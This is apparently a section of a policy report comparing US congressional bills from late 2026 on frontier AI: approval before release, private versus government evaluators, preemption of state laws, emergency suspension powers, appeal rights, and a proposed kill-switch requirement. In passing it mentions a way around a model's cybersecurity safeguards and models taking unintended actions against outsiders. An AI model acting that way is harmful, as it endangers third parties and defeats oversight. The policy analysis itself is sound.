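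### What the bills before Congress would change

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for frontier AI. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | By what standard | Must a developer wait for approval? |
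|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation rules under the new regulator | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Tests come before deployment, and the commerce secretary could block release |

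The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest to drug law. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would still be a big change, because a civilian regulator would decide under a law that Congress had debated, and every developer of an advanced model would face the same requirement.

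Drug companies run their own trials, and FDA scientists review the data. Under MONITOR, as under FRONTIER, private verifiers would do much of the work. This could bring in expertise that the government lacks, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the lenient ones will get more business. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act seem to have seen this risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

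Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced that version on 23 July. It set duties that grew stricter with each tier. It would have let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Under a rule like this, officials would have had to put their reasons in writing in June, and a way around one model's cybersecurity safeguards might not have met the high standard for suspension.

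The July bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revised version keeps stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Without binding federal standards, the verifiers could describe what a model does, but the law would not define an acceptable result.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who says companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Testing before internal use would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, which a law limited to releases would not cover. The government could also limit how fast a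 company's models gain new capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

The secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a model without the tests and standards meant to guide the decision. The situation would resemble that of June 2026, except that the government would be acting under a statute.

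The right of appeal gets much less attention than the power to block. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process". Under any of the three proposals, a company could normally challenge a final refusal in federal court, because American law allows this for most agency decisions unless Congress says otherwise. But courts are slow enough that a model could be out of date before a judge ruled. A fast hearing within the agency, like the one for suspended drugs, would help a developer more.

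Other proposals would control models without an approval system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is closer to a recall power than to a licence. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but the negotiators appeared to be far from a deal.

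Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong bill. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. SAFE is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor.

Passing one of these bills might not end the improvised system. If Congress created a careful approval process but left export-control law unchanged, officials who found the new process too slow, or who expected to lose under it, could go back to using export controls. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it uses.
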